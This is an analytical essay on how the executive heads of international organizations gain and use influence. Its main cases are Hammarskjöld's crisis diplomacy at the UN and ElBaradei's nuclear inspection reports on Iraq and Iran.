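# How the heads of international organizations gain, use and lose power

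## What an executive head is and what the office can do

An executive head is the person who runs an international organization's permanent staff. The United Nations calls this person the Secretary-General, the World Health Organization the Director-General, the World Bank the President and the International Monetary Fund the Managing Director. The governments that created these posts gave their holders few formal powers. An executive head cannot levy a tax, pass a law or send soldiers anywhere without governments' agreement. Governments also appoint the head and fund the organization.

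Wouters and Odermatt (2016), in *Individual Leadership in Guiding Change in Global Governance Institutions*, call the UN Secretary-General's role relatively minor on paper, but find that some holders brought about meaningful change. An entrepreneurial head is one who uses the office to add tasks, authority or independence that member states had not asked for. It is unclear where such a head gets the power to do this. A sceptic would add that the head may not have had this power at all, and that governments would have made the same changes under anyone.

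### How states build an international organization

States create an international organization by signing a treaty that sets out its purposes, membership and organs. The member states meet in governing bodies, typically an assembly of all members and a smaller council or board that meets more often. At the UN, all members sit in the General Assembly, while the Security Council deals with war and peace. The Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each hold a veto. The secretariat, the permanent international staff, prepares the work of these bodies and carries out their decisions. The executive head directs the secretariat. The mandate is whatever the treaty and later decisions of the member states authorize the organization or its head to do.

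An international staff that owes its duty to the organization rather than to governments is only about a century old. Before the First World War, governments temporarily lent their own officials to international bureaux. Dag Hammarskjöld, the second UN Secretary-General, described this history in his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961). The first plan for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, also relied on national officials. Nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, would have taken turns serving the League's Council. Sir Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead recruited a single staff whose members owed their duty only to the League while they worked there.

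States delegate work to executive heads and their permanent staff because the staff can keep records, monitor compliance and build up expertise, which a conference that meets and disbands cannot do. The staff can also do jobs that no government would trust a rival to do, such as supervising a ceasefire. Mikkelsen (2023), in *The Role of the Executive Head in Inter-Governmental Organisations*, reviews the theories built on this reasoning. The most common treats member states as principals who delegate tasks to an agent, the secretariat, and thereby accept that it will have some authority and autonomy. Mikkelsen also discusses a 1999 article by Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, who trace that autonomy to the legitimacy that people grant to a rule-bound bureaucracy and to the secretariat's control over expertise and information.

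Delegation therefore leaves the head some discretion, meaning a range of choices the head can make before member states can or will intervene. To restrain a head, governments must learn what the head is doing, object to it, and then agree among themselves on a correction, and any of these steps can fail. Discretion will tend to be wide where governments are divided or poorly informed, and narrow where a single government can act alone, such as by withholding money.

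### Formal powers, and the UN Charter as an example

Treaties and rules of procedure give executive heads some mixture of five powers. Many heads appoint the staff. Many draft the budget, which the governing body may amend but rarely rewrites from scratch. Some may propose items for the agenda. Most report to the members, and so choose which facts and failures to put before them. Heads can also convene governments, experts or warring parties, though nobody has to come. These powers let the head speak first or frame the choice, but governments make the decision.

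The legal basis of the office can be thin, as the five short articles of Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter show. Under Article 97, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, and the Secretary-General is the organization's "chief administrative officer", a phrase that was new. Hammarskjöld argued that it gave the Secretary-General a constitutional right to run the administration, whereas the League's organs could have arranged its administration as they liked.

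Article 98 obliges the Secretary-General to act in that capacity at meetings of the main UN organs and to make an annual report to the General Assembly. It also requires the Secretary-General to perform "such other functions as are entrusted to him by these organs", a clause that the League's founding treaty lacked. The drafters did not limit the kind of function, so the Security Council or the Assembly may assign political tasks, such as organizing a military force or arranging a withdrawal, as well as clerical ones. They do not have to assign any, and this article does not allow the Secretary-General to take on such tasks without being asked.

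Under Article 99, the Secretary-General may bring to the Security Council's attention any matter which "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security, without a request or approval from any government. Hammarskjöld reported that legal scholars also read into the article a power to make inquiries and hold informal talks, because someone entitled to warn of a threat must be free to find out whether one exists. Article 99 gives the Secretary-General no power over the Council's response, and the Council may do nothing. *Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter*, an encyclopedia entry on doc.surf, records that António Guterres invoked the article in 2023 over the war in Gaza, calling for a ceasefire. It also records that Kofi Annan, an earlier Secretary-General, had reservations about using the article because it can draw the holder out of an administrative role and into a political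 one.

This mixture of clerk and statesman was deliberate, at least on the American side. By Hammarskjöld's account, the United States considered early in the planning giving the organization both a President and a Secretary-General, then combined the two offices. His reading deserves some caution, because the Soviet Union was accusing him of bias in the Congo when he gave the lecture, and he had strong reason to find a political role in the Charter. Still, the wording of Articles 98 and 99 supports his main point.

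Article 100 of the UN Charter protects the office by barring the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government. Governments also undertake not to try to influence them. American investigations into the loyalty of US citizens on the UN staff tested this rule in 1952 and 1953. According to Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General held that dismissing an official on a government's mere suspicion, while the government withheld its evidence, would amount to taking instructions. The US government then set up procedures for hearings and for passing on information.

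Under Article 101 the Secretary-General appoints the staff, within Staff Regulations that the General Assembly adopts. The Secretary-General also enacts the more detailed Staff Rules, according to the United Nations repertory of practice on Article 97. In recruiting staff, the Secretary-General must put efficiency, competence and integrity first, with due regard to a wide geographical spread. During preparations in London in 1945, one delegation proposed requiring each government's consent to the hiring of its nationals. Most states voted this down because it would have given governments leverage over the Secretary-General.

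### Five things every head depends on

Whatever a treaty provides, a head can act only with support that other people control.

A head depends on governments for appointment and reappointment, and their choice of person already limits what the office will do. Wouters and Odermatt note that member states may prefer somebody who will not overshadow national leaders. *Mediating power?*, a statistical study of the heads of 69 organizations between 1970 and 2017, finds that powerful countries are better placed to secure these posts.

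A legal mandate comes next. This is a passage in the treaty or in a resolution that authorizes what the head proposes to do. Vague mandates leave the head more discretion than precise ones. Hammarskjöld observed that the most controversial tasks tended to come with the vaguest mandates, because the text recorded only the minimum on which governments could agree. A head who decides the rest takes the blame if governments later disagree about what they meant.

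International organizations get their money mostly from member states, as compulsory dues or voluntary contributions. Development banks are a partial exception because they can borrow and earn interest. A large contributor can reshape a programme without winning a vote by paying late or attaching conditions. When Annan became UN Secretary-General in 1997, the US Congress wanted reform before it would pay the United States' overdue dues. According to Wouters and Odermatt, his proposals to meet American requests included a new post of Deputy Secretary-General and a staff code of conduct.

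The head relies on staff for information and to carry out decisions. The head needs them to be competent and to put the organization ahead of their home governments, which is harder when their careers depend on those governments. Hammarskjöld accepted some officials on short-term loan from national civil services, but thought that a share above roughly a third would seriously strain the secretariat's ability to serve only the organization.

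Finally, a head needs states willing to carry out decisions. Executive heads have no police or courts of their own, so a decision takes effect only when governments change their laws, supply troops or let inspectors in. A labour convention, for example, protects factory workers only after a parliament ratifies it and national inspectors enforce it.

*Theorizing the role of executive heads in international organizations* (Hall and Woods, 2018) identifies three kinds of constraint on heads: legal-political, resource and bureaucratic. Drawing on interviews with heads and senior managers, it argues that leaders can push back on each. If this is right, heads partly create their own support. Annan's reforms are a modest example. He separated the measures he could take at once on his own authority from those that needed the members' consent. He began with the first group and spent his effort on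 persuading governments about the second.

### Cox's thesis and the case against it

The modern argument about executive heads starts with *The Executive Head* (1969), an essay by Robert Cox, a political scientist who was himself an international official. Cox proposed that how well the head leads "may prove to be the most critical single determinant" of how far an international organization grows. By growth he meant taking on more tasks and more authority, so the claim does not imply that the head decides wars or trade disputes. But Cox also suggested that a head who protects and develops the position may create a new, if slender, base of power in the world.

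Cox's account, as Mikkelsen presents it, centres on the head's relationships with the bureaucracy, the member states and the international system. The first determines what the head is able to do, and the second how much political support there will be for doing it. The third requires the head to see clearly which initiatives world politics permits at a given moment, an ability Cox considered the basic personal qualification for the job. He did not think quiet diplomacy was enough. He cites Edward Phelan, a former Director-General of the International Labour Organization (ILO), who said that behind-the-scenes consultations keep a head informed and exert a gentle influence but decide nothing.

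Cox worked at the ILO for some twenty-five years, and his early model was its first director, Albert Thomas. The ILO, founded in 1919, sets labour standards through a body of government, employer and worker delegates. Thomas, a Frenchman, took over in 1920, when the organization existed mostly on paper, and led it until his death in 1932. Phelan's *Recalling Albert Thomas* describes how he built a multinational staff without a precedent to copy, travelled constantly to persuade ministers, employers and unions, and imposed decisions on the Governing Body until its members learned to govern. When France denied that the ILO had any competence over agriculture, Thomas argued against his own country's government at the international court in The Hague and won. France accepted the ruling.

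Phelan worked under Thomas for twelve years and was speaking in his memory, so his account is an admirer's. The court case is the strongest evidence in it because it does not depend on Phelan's opinion of Thomas. Thomas took a disputed mandate to judges and came away with a wider one than France, a powerful member, wanted. He still needed the judges to agree and France to comply.

Drummond seems to have been a very different kind of official from Thomas. He never addressed the League's Assembly, and he kept his political work to confidential contacts. In an essay reprinted in Cox and Sinclair (1996), Cox asks whether the League would have fared better in the late 1930s under someone like Thomas. Drummond seems to have thought that the job itself would have made such a person fail. There was more agreement that the ILO would have become only a technical information bureau under Drummond's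 approach. Both questions apply a counterfactual test, which is whether the outcome would have occurred under a different head or through governments alone. The test is hard to apply here because the two men differed in temperament but their organizations also differed in subject. The League dealt with war and territory and the ILO with working conditions, and governments may have tolerated more initiative where less was at stake.

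The opposing view is that executive heads have almost no independent influence. John Mearsheimer, a leading member of the realist school, which explains world politics by the power and interests of states, argued in the 1990s that institutions basically reflect the distribution of power and have no independent effect on how states behave. If so, a head who seems to lead is only going where strong members already wanted to go, or where they do not care. Mikkelsen objects that the conditions attached to an IMF rescue change what governments do. He grants, though, that the claim might have held if Mearsheimer had confined it to great powers. That is a large concession, since great powers are the members a head most needs to influence. Andrew Moravcsik makes a related criticism about Europe, crediting governments with bargains that others attribute to officials.

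Milder versions of the state-centred view hold that heads have some influence, but only within limits. Cox himself, with Harold Jacobson, studied decision-making in eight organizations and concluded in 1973 that the more politically important an organization's field, the less autonomy it achieves. He went further after the United States gave notice that it would leave the ILO. *Labor and hegemony* (1977) explained the decision by the structure of American power and the foreign policy of the American labour federation. ILO heads had tried for decades to make the organization more independent by adding technical tasks, but Cox now wrote that this strategy had been "almost totally irrelevant" to the issue.

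The two essays do not strictly contradict each other, since a head might do more than anyone else to enlarge an organization and still be helpless when its most powerful member decides to leave. But one emphasizes a head's influence and the other its limits. Single cases seldom show which emphasis is more accurate because, as Hall and Woods point out, the powers and circumstances of heads vary so much that outcomes are hard to attribute to one leader.

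## Creating new tasks: Hammarskjöld at the United Nations, 1953–1961

Dag Hammarskjöld, a Swedish economist and civil servant, became UN Secretary-General in April 1953. Before his death in September 1961, he handled five crises by much the same method and with different results. His tenure is therefore a better test of a head's influence than a single episode. When governments could not agree on what to do, they gave him a vague request. He told them how he intended to interpret it, acted accordingly unless they stopped him, and later used what he had done as a precedent. UN peacekeeping and preventive diplomacy both developed largely in this way.

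### The Peking mission, 1954–55

In late 1954 China was holding eleven American airmen who had served in the Korean War under the UN Command, the American-led force that fought in the UN's name. China's Communist government had little reason to listen to the UN, which had fought against it in Korea and still gave China's seat to the rival government on Taiwan. The scholar Peter Wallensteen, quoted in an account by the United Nations library, thought the United States was handing over the problem so that the UN would take the blame for any failure.

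Hammarskjöld recorded the preparations in an aide-mémoire, kept in a file called *Peking story (American prisoners in China)*. In early December he warned the American representatives that they could not both condemn China and negotiate with it. They kept the condemnation. They had planned for the President of the General Assembly to negotiate, but on 6 December the US ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, proposed the Secretary-General instead. Hammarskjöld replied that he did not feel he could refuse a task assigned under Article 98. That night he considered sending a Swiss intermediary, but decided that nobody available had enough standing to interest Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, and concluded that he would have to go himself.

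Hammarskjöld secured his reading of the mandate before the vote. A telegram held by the State Department (1954) records that he took the draft resolution as authority to do whatever he judged best. On 8 December he told Lodge about the trip. By his own account he was informing Lodge, not consulting him, so that Washington could still amend the text or object in the debate. Lodge praised the plan so strongly that Hammarskjöld thought the US government could no longer back out. British officials advised him to sound out Zhou first, but he thought Zhou was more likely to refuse an indirect inquiry than a direct request from the head of the UN.

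On 10 December the Assembly condemned the detention by 47 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions, as Time reported, and asked the Secretary-General to seek the men's release. Within minutes Hammarskjöld cabled Zhou to request a meeting. He never sent Zhou the resolution, and based his request on his independent responsibilities as Secretary-General, which he derived from the Charter "rather than from the resolution itself". This argument became known as the Peking formula. It allowed Zhou to receive him without accepting a condemnation by an organization that excluded his government, and Zhou agreed six days later.

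Hammarskjöld therefore described his authority differently to different governments. He presented the resolution to the Americans as sufficient authority but treated it as beside the point with the Chinese. According to the Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai and Soviet Ambassador Pavel Yudin* (1955), he went further with a Soviet official at the UN, saying that a Secretary-General could not simply enforce the Assembly majority's decisions and that he would have made the trip without any resolution. The Soviet government passed these remarks on to Zhou and believed that Hammarskjöld had intended it to do so. The remarks are better evidence of how he wanted Zhou to see him than of what he would have done.

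Hammarskjöld met Zhou four times in January 1955, but China did not announce the airmen's release until about the beginning of August. A footnote to *Telegram From Ambassador U. Alexis Johnson to the Department of State* (Johnson, 1955) summarizes Zhou's message that China was freeing the men to maintain friendship with Hammarskjöld, not because of the UN resolution.

There are other explanations for the release. China announced it the week its ambassadorial talks with the United States opened in Geneva. Krishna Menon, an Indian envoy, had also raised the prisoners with Mao Zedong and Zhou. In June the N.Z. Press Association's *Release of U.S. Airmen* reported that American officials expected China to time further releases to Menon's visit to Washington. Johnson found Hammarskjöld still very sensitive about Menon's role. China may well have freed the airmen for the sake of the talks, in which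 case it lost nothing by thanking Hammarskjöld. His clearer achievement was to open a channel to China's government, with which the UN had no relations, and to give it a way to release the men without appearing to obey the Assembly.

In April 1956 the Security Council asked Hammarskjöld to arrange measures to reduce tension along Israel's armistice lines. He accepted, and restated for the record the legal claim that the Charter would have allowed him to do this on his own responsibility.

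### Suez and the first peacekeeping force, 1956

On 29 October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt under a secret arrangement with Britain and France, which then attacked to take control of the Suez Canal. Both countries were permanent members of the Security Council, and they vetoed action there. Hammarskjöld told the Council on 31 October that a Secretary-General must serve the principles of the Charter as well as its members, and that they were free to act if they preferred another view of his duties. In effect he was offering to resign. The matter then went to an emergency session of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

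Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, proposed an international force that would give the invaders an acceptable way to withdraw. Early on 4 November the Assembly asked Hammarskjöld for a plan within 48 hours. He submitted a first report that day and the final one on 6 November, and the Assembly approved its principles on 7 November. The first members of the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) reached Egypt on 12 November. The UN had sent military observers to the Middle East and South Asia since 1948, but *Retaining Flexibility* (Drohan, 2023) identifies UNEF as the first armed peacekeeping mission.

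Hammarskjöld's reports of 4 and 6 November settled questions that the Assembly's request had left open. He proposed that the Assembly appoint UNEF's commander, who would take instructions from the Secretary-General, whereas in Korea the UN had left command to the United States. The force would include no troops from the permanent members, and it would enter Egypt only with Egypt's consent. He also wrote that the force was not intended to influence the military balance, and therefore the political balance, between the parties. Its soldiers would stand between armies that had already agreed to stop fighting, and would follow the invaders as they withdrew.

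Pearson, Hammarskjöld and several others share the credit for UNEF. Pearson made the political proposal and won the votes for it. A year earlier, he had suggested a UN border force to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, who turned him down. Hammarskjöld at first doubted that anyone could create a force so quickly, but he then designed it and negotiated its entry with Egypt. Lodge and the Indian, Norwegian and Colombian delegates helped him. The Canadian history site suezcrisis.ca also gives major credit to Ralph Bunche, one of Hammarskjöld's key advisers, and to Tommy Burns, the Canadian general who commanded the force. Only Pearson received a Nobel Peace Prize for it. The United Nations library presents Hammarskjöld as the "helmsman" of the enterprise, but its account draws on papers co-edited by his close assistant, Andrew Cordier.

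None of these people could have created the force if Britain and France had been determined to stay. Both had lost the support of most governments, including the United States, and said that they would stop fighting if the UN sent a force. By contrast, when Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary in the same weeks, the Assembly demanded that they leave and asked for UN observers to check. The Soviet Union refused, and neither Hammarskjöld nor the Assembly could make it comply.

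### How an improvised force became a standing practice

The Assembly had set up UNEF as a temporary answer to one emergency. Hammarskjöld drew general rules from that experience in the United Nations' *Summary study of the experience derived from the establishment and operation of the Force* (1958). He told an Assembly committee that he had produced the study without being asked because the UN had worked without precedents in 1956, at great speed and with considerable risk of mistakes, and had no excuse for being unprepared again.

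The study contains the three principles that people still associate with UN peacekeeping:

- **Consent.** The UN may not station soldiers in a country without its government's agreement, or use another country's troops without that country's agreement.
- **Impartiality.** The force may not impose a political solution or take sides in an internal conflict. It excludes units from the permanent members and from countries with a special interest in the dispute.
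- **Limited use of force.** Soldiers may never be the first to use armed force. They may answer an armed attack, including an attempt to drive them by force from positions they hold under orders.

Hammarskjöld also limited his own office by holding that only the Assembly or the Security Council could decide to launch an operation, and that the terms of each decision would limit his authority. Within an operation, however, he wanted considerable freedom. He recommended using the model of the UNEF Advisory Committee again, in which selected governments discussed policy with him in closed meetings. The committee recorded dissent but did not vote, and he made the final decision.

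Hammarskjöld suggested in the study that the Assembly approve some of these rules for future guidance, but he had dropped the request by the time he presented the study on 5 November 1958. The committee's record shows that he saw no need for action, nobody asked to speak, and the chairman closed the item. No government had voted for the rules or contested them in the committee, but Hammarskjöld now had a written account of UN practice to which he could refer.

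The need for Egypt's consent proved to be a real limit on UNEF. Egypt had promised to act in good faith when deciding whether the force should stay, and Hammarskjöld hoped this would at least lead to discussions before any withdrawal. In 1967 Egypt asked the force to leave. Hammarskjöld's successor, U Thant, replied that it could remain only while Egypt consented, and ordered it out. War between Egypt and Israel began within weeks.

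### Lebanon: acting when the Council could not

In June 1958, after Lebanon complained that its neighbours were arming rebels, the Security Council asked Hammarskjöld to send a group of observers to the border. In July a coup overthrew the monarchy in Iraq, and American marines landed in Lebanon at its president's request. The Soviet Union vetoed an American draft resolution and then a milder Japanese one that would have let the Secretary-General strengthen the UN's presence. Hammarskjöld told the Council that he would enlarge the observer group anyway. He said he would keep members informed and accept the consequences if they disapproved. The group grew to several hundred observers.

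When he was reappointed in September 1957, Hammarskjöld told the General Assembly that a Secretary-General should act without guidance from governments if this was necessary to fill a vacuum in the arrangements for keeping the peace. He applied this argument to Lebanon the following year, when the members of the Security Council could not agree on a new resolution. The June resolution was still in force, and he took the members' speeches to mean that they all wanted the situation to improve.

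Normally a permanent member can protect itself by vetoing Council action. But once Hammarskjöld had announced his plan, a member that disliked it needed a new Council decision to stop him, and any other permanent member could veto that decision.

Nobody tried to stop him in this case. The Soviet Union was demanding that the Americans leave, which more observers would help them to do, and Lebanon's government consented to the additional observers. In August the Assembly asked him for "practical arrangements" to help foreign troops withdraw early from Lebanon and from Jordan, where British soldiers had landed (United Nations, 1958). Hammarskjöld considered this wording broad enough to allow any operation short of enforcement.

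He did not use all of that freedom. In the United Nations study two months later, he raised objections to sending a force to Lebanon or Jordan that would also apply to the Congo. He argued that an armed UN force in Lebanon would probably have become a party to the country's internal conflicts, and that Jordan's government thought a force would be hard to reconcile with its sovereignty. He also pointed out that neither country had a line between two armies where UN troops could stand.

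### Laos and preventive diplomacy

In Laos, Hammarskjöld established a UN presence without soldiers or a new resolution. The Laotian government accused North Vietnam of aggression in September 1959 and asked for a UN force. Over Soviet objections, the Security Council sent a subcommittee to gather information. The subcommittee did not establish that North Vietnamese regular troops had invaded. In November Hammarskjöld visited Laos at its government's invitation and left a personal representative there, the Finnish official Sakari Tuomioja, to advise mainly on economic development. The Soviet Union objected again. But because Tuomioja was a civilian and the Laotian government had agreed to his presence, the rule that only the Council or Assembly could send troops did not apply.

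Hammarskjöld called this kind of work "preventive diplomacy" in the introduction to his annual report of August 1960. He meant keeping new local conflicts outside the rivalry between the American and Soviet blocs. He accepted that the UN could do little about disputes in which the blocs were already directly engaged. Elsewhere it could move into a vacuum before either bloc did, and each might accept this to keep the other out. Diplomats now use the phrase more broadly, for efforts to stop any dispute from becoming violent.

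His definition depends on both blocs preferring a UN presence to a contest between them. In Laos that preference did not last. Soon after a coup in August 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union were supplying opposing sides in a civil war, and a UN development adviser could not prevent it.

### The Congo, 1960–61

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within days the army mutinied, Belgian troops intervened without the new government's consent, and the mining province of Katanga declared that it was seceding. The Congolese government asked the UN for military help. Hammarskjöld used Article 99 to convene the Security Council, which approved the operation he proposed.

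The Congo mandate was a single paragraph authorizing Hammarskjöld to provide military assistance, in consultation with the Congolese government, until that government thought its own security forces could do their job. In his Oxford lecture, Hammarskjöld recalled telling the Council in advance that he would follow the principles developed for UNEF. The Council later approved a fuller statement of those principles, but it still left wide gaps. Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba wanted UN troops to help end Katanga's secession. Hammarskjöld refused, saying they could not take part in an internal conflict, and Lumumba turned to the Soviet Union for aircraft and trucks.

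In September President Joseph Kasavubu and Lumumba each declared the other dismissed. The mandate required Hammarskjöld to consult the government, but rivals with different foreign supporters now claimed to be the government. UN officials in the capital, Cordier among them, closed the airports and the radio station to prevent violence. The closures hurt Lumumba more than Kasavubu, who could broadcast from a friendly neighbouring country.

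The Soviet Union accused Hammarskjöld of serving the West and vetoed a resolution that supported his conduct of the operation, but a large majority in the Assembly backed him. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then demanded that he resign and proposed to replace the office with three secretaries-general. Hammarskjöld refused to resign. After Lumumba's murder became known in February 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would no longer recognize him as Secretary-General, much as it had treated his predecessor, Trygve Lie.

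Council members put aside enough of their disagreements that month to let UN troops use force, as a last resort, to prevent civil war. In September, fighting broke out between those troops and Katangan forces. Hammarskjöld was flying to meet Katanga's leader about a ceasefire when his plane crashed near Ndola, in what is now Zambia, on the night of 17–18 September 1961. He and everyone travelling with him died, and later inquiries have not settled what caused the crash.

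### The Oxford lecture and whether interpretation can be neutral

Hammarskjöld had answered the Soviet charge in his Oxford lecture of 30 May 1961. He began with Khrushchev's reported remark that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. If that were true, he argued, the world would have to give up the idea of an international civil service and return to where it had stood in 1919.

In his defence, Hammarskjöld distinguished two meanings of neutrality. The League's officials had tried to stay neutral by leaving political decisions to governments. He argued that a Secretary-General given political tasks under Article 98 could not do this, but could still be neutral by favouring no country or ideology.

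He then considered what to do when governments disagreed about a resolution they had already adopted. The Secretary-General should ask them to settle the question whenever they could. If they could not, the resolution would still be in force, and Hammarskjöld thought that a Secretary-General had no right to abandon it merely because carrying it out would offend some members. The Secretary-General could look for guidance to the Charter, international law and earlier resolutions, and could consult delegations and advisory committees in private. Some matters would still be left to his personal judgement, and in deciding them he had to watch his own sympathies as a judge does. Hammarskjöld called this ultimately "a question of integrity".

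The obvious objection is that interpreting a mandate is a political act, even when the interpreter is honest. In September 1960, closing the airports favoured one Congolese leader and leaving them open would have favoured the other, so neither choice was impartial in its effect, even if Hammarskjöld's motives were. Comparing him to a judge only weakly answers this objection, because the losing party in a court case can usually appeal, while a government that disliked Hammarskjöld's interpretation had to persuade the same deadlocked Security Council.

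Hammarskjöld granted part of this. He said openly that political judgement was unavoidable, and two weeks later he told reporters that there was no neutral man but that a man of integrity could take neutral action. His history of the civil service raises a more serious difficulty. He observed that national officials could stay out of politics only because a higher authority could always take the political decisions, but the Council often could not do that for him. His case for acting anyway is strong as an argument about legal duty, since waiting would also have had political consequences in the Congo. But it gives a government no reason to accept the results of his judgement if that government believes its side is losing.

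### Why the method stopped working

Hammarskjöld treated the absence of an order to stop as permission to continue. This worked as long as the governments that could obstruct him preferred his action to the alternatives, or did not care enough to fight it. In 1954 the Soviet and Indian governments wanted the Peking visit to succeed, and their delegations later indicated that they had urged Zhou to accept it. In 1956 the invaders needed a way out of Egypt, and in 1958 the Americans needed one out of Lebanon.

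There was no such common interest in the Congo once its government split. The Soviet Union had a client to protect, and it came to see the UN operation as a tool of its opponents. It could not get the Council to recall Hammarskjöld's troops, but it could withhold money and refuse to deal with him. Several members would not pay their share of the costs of the Suez and Congo operations, so in December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (1961) whether those costs were expenses of the organization under the Charter.

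The size and length of the operation made this worse. Hammarskjöld could complete the Peking mission with one journey, and UNEF had a ceasefire line to watch. In the Congo he had a force that grew to nearly 20,000 soldiers, and for months he had to take new decisions, each of which helped or hurt somebody. Leland Goodrich, an American scholar of the UN whom Cox quotes in *The Executive Head*, concluded in 1962 that governments should not leave the Secretary-General with responsibilities that exceeded his powers and exposed him to serious political attack. Hammarskjöld had accepted many such responsibilities and argued that he was not free to give them up.

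The operation continued after his death, and UN troops ended Katanga's secession in January 1963. The UN also kept peacekeeping as one of its functions, although the Security Council took closer control of later missions.

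## Publishing independent findings: ElBaradei at the nuclear agency, 1997–2009

Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer and diplomat, headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1997 to 2009. Unlike Hammarskjöld, who had to turn vague requests into authority to act, ElBaradei had the fairly clear task of telling governments what his inspectors had found in other countries' nuclear facilities. Governments decided what to do with the findings, but he chose how to word them, and his wording on Iraq and Iran hindered American policy.

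### How the agency reports

The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors visit the declared sites, take measurements and samples, and compare the results with the country's accounts. They report to the Director General, the agency's executive head, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. Only the Board can formally find a country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

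A Director General's report is often the only detailed account by inspectors who have been inside the facilities and do not work for a government with a stake in the findings. Governments that dislike its conclusions have to argue against them, sometimes with intelligence they would rather keep secret. ElBaradei guarded his control of the text. When critics accused him in 2004 of showing drafts to Iran, he replied that "not a single paragraph" went to any country before publication, according to WSWS (2004), a socialist news site.

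### Two reports on Iraq

By late 2002 the US government was claiming that Iraq had restarted the nuclear weapons programme that inspectors had dismantled in the 1990s. Much of the case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most American intelligence agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. There were also reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Inspectors, who had been out of Iraq since 1998, returned in November 2002 with wider powers from the Security Council.

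ElBaradei gave the Council his early results on 27 January 2003, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. After 139 inspections at about 106 locations, his staff had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. Iraq said it wanted the tubes for copying a conventional rocket. ElBaradei reported that they appeared consistent with that purpose and would not suit centrifuges unless modified, but that his staff were still investigating. He said only that he lacked information about the uranium and would like more. He also went beyond his findings and asked the Council for a few more months of inspections, which he called "a valuable investment in peace" because they could help avoid a war.

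ElBaradei could say much more on 7 March, in an update also titled *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. The inspectors had now made 218 inspections at 141 sites, and the agency had brought in experts on centrifuge manufacture. They used Iraqi design documents, purchase records and committee minutes to trace the origin of the tubes' exact dimensions. Before 1987, Iraqi engineers had measured a few imported rockets and tried to copy them, with little success. A series of committees had then changed the specifications. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

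The uranium claim depended on documents, supplied by several governments, that appeared to record a sale by Niger to Iraq. Inspectors compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that they were "not authentic". ElBaradei called the specific allegations unfounded and said that overall there was "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived weapons programme. He had reported in January that inspectors had found nothing so far, and in March he also rejected the main evidence for such a programme.

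After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team, searched Iraq, questioned captured officials and read seized files. In *Nuclear*, a volume of its 2004 report, the group agreed with ElBaradei on all the main points. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it. It found no sign that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, but it did find a letter in which an Iraqi embassy turned down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium. The group concluded that 81-millimetre rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

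Some of the group's other findings are less favourable to ElBaradei. Iraq had built earlier versions of the rocket with lower-grade tubes, so its insistence on such high specifications was odd. The group attributed this partly to bureaucratic momentum. In a letter of 6 March, the day before ElBaradei spoke, Iraq wrongly told the agency that its older rockets met the stricter specifications. The former head of the centrifuge programme had kept forbidden documents and components, and senior Iraqis assumed that Saddam would restart the programme once sanctions ended. ElBaradei was right about what Iraq was doing, but he could learn little from inspections about what Saddam hoped to do later.

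ElBaradei's findings were right, but they did not prevent the war. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was "frankly wrong", as Zunes recalls in *El Baradei and the IAEA's Nobel Peace Prize*. In mid-March the US government advised ElBaradei to take his inspectors out of Baghdad, according to a United Nations (2003) press briefing, and the invasion began within days. His findings gave other governments a good reason to refuse the Security Council resolution that Britain and the United States wanted. But France, Germany and Russia already opposed the war, and the United States was willing to invade without a resolution.

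Another Director General would probably have said much the same about the Niger documents, since anyone who had genuine letters could make the comparison. ElBaradei had more choice in what to say about the tubes, and a more timid head could have called the question open until the invasion. But the Energy Department's specialists had reached his view independently. He contributed mostly by stating it in public, from a post where the US government could not overrule him.

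### Iran and the words "no evidence"

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had kept secret. ElBaradei identified several breaches of Iran's reporting obligations in June and August 2003, and the IAEA's November report added many more. By then Iran had admitted to working on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12. It had enriched small amounts of uranium and separated a little plutonium without telling the agency. ElBaradei wrote in the November report that Iran's "policy of concealment" had continued until October.

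Two paragraphs later he wrote that there was "no evidence" to date that the undeclared material and activities were related to a nuclear weapons programme. In the next sentence he warned that, after so much concealment, the agency would need time to conclude that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Questions U.N. Findings on Iran's Bid for Nuclear Arms* reported that John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, called the "no evidence" finding "simply impossible to believe".

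Part of this dispute was about what counts as evidence. To an inspector, evidence may mean something that links the material to a bomb, such as a warhead drawing. In ordinary reasoning, it is anything that makes a conclusion more likely, and 18 years of secret enrichment by a country with no working nuclear power station surely does that. "No proof" would have been a safer phrase, and harder for Iran to quote in its own defence.

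American intelligence agencies concluded in December 2007 that Iran had run a weapons programme but halted it in autumn 2003. ElBaradei later said that this vindicated his agency. The finding supported his doubts about claims that Iran was building a weapon after 2003, but it also meant that Iran had been working on weapons during part of the period covered by his November report. The inspectors may well have had no evidence of this work, in which case the phrase accurately described what they had found but was misleading about what Iran had done.

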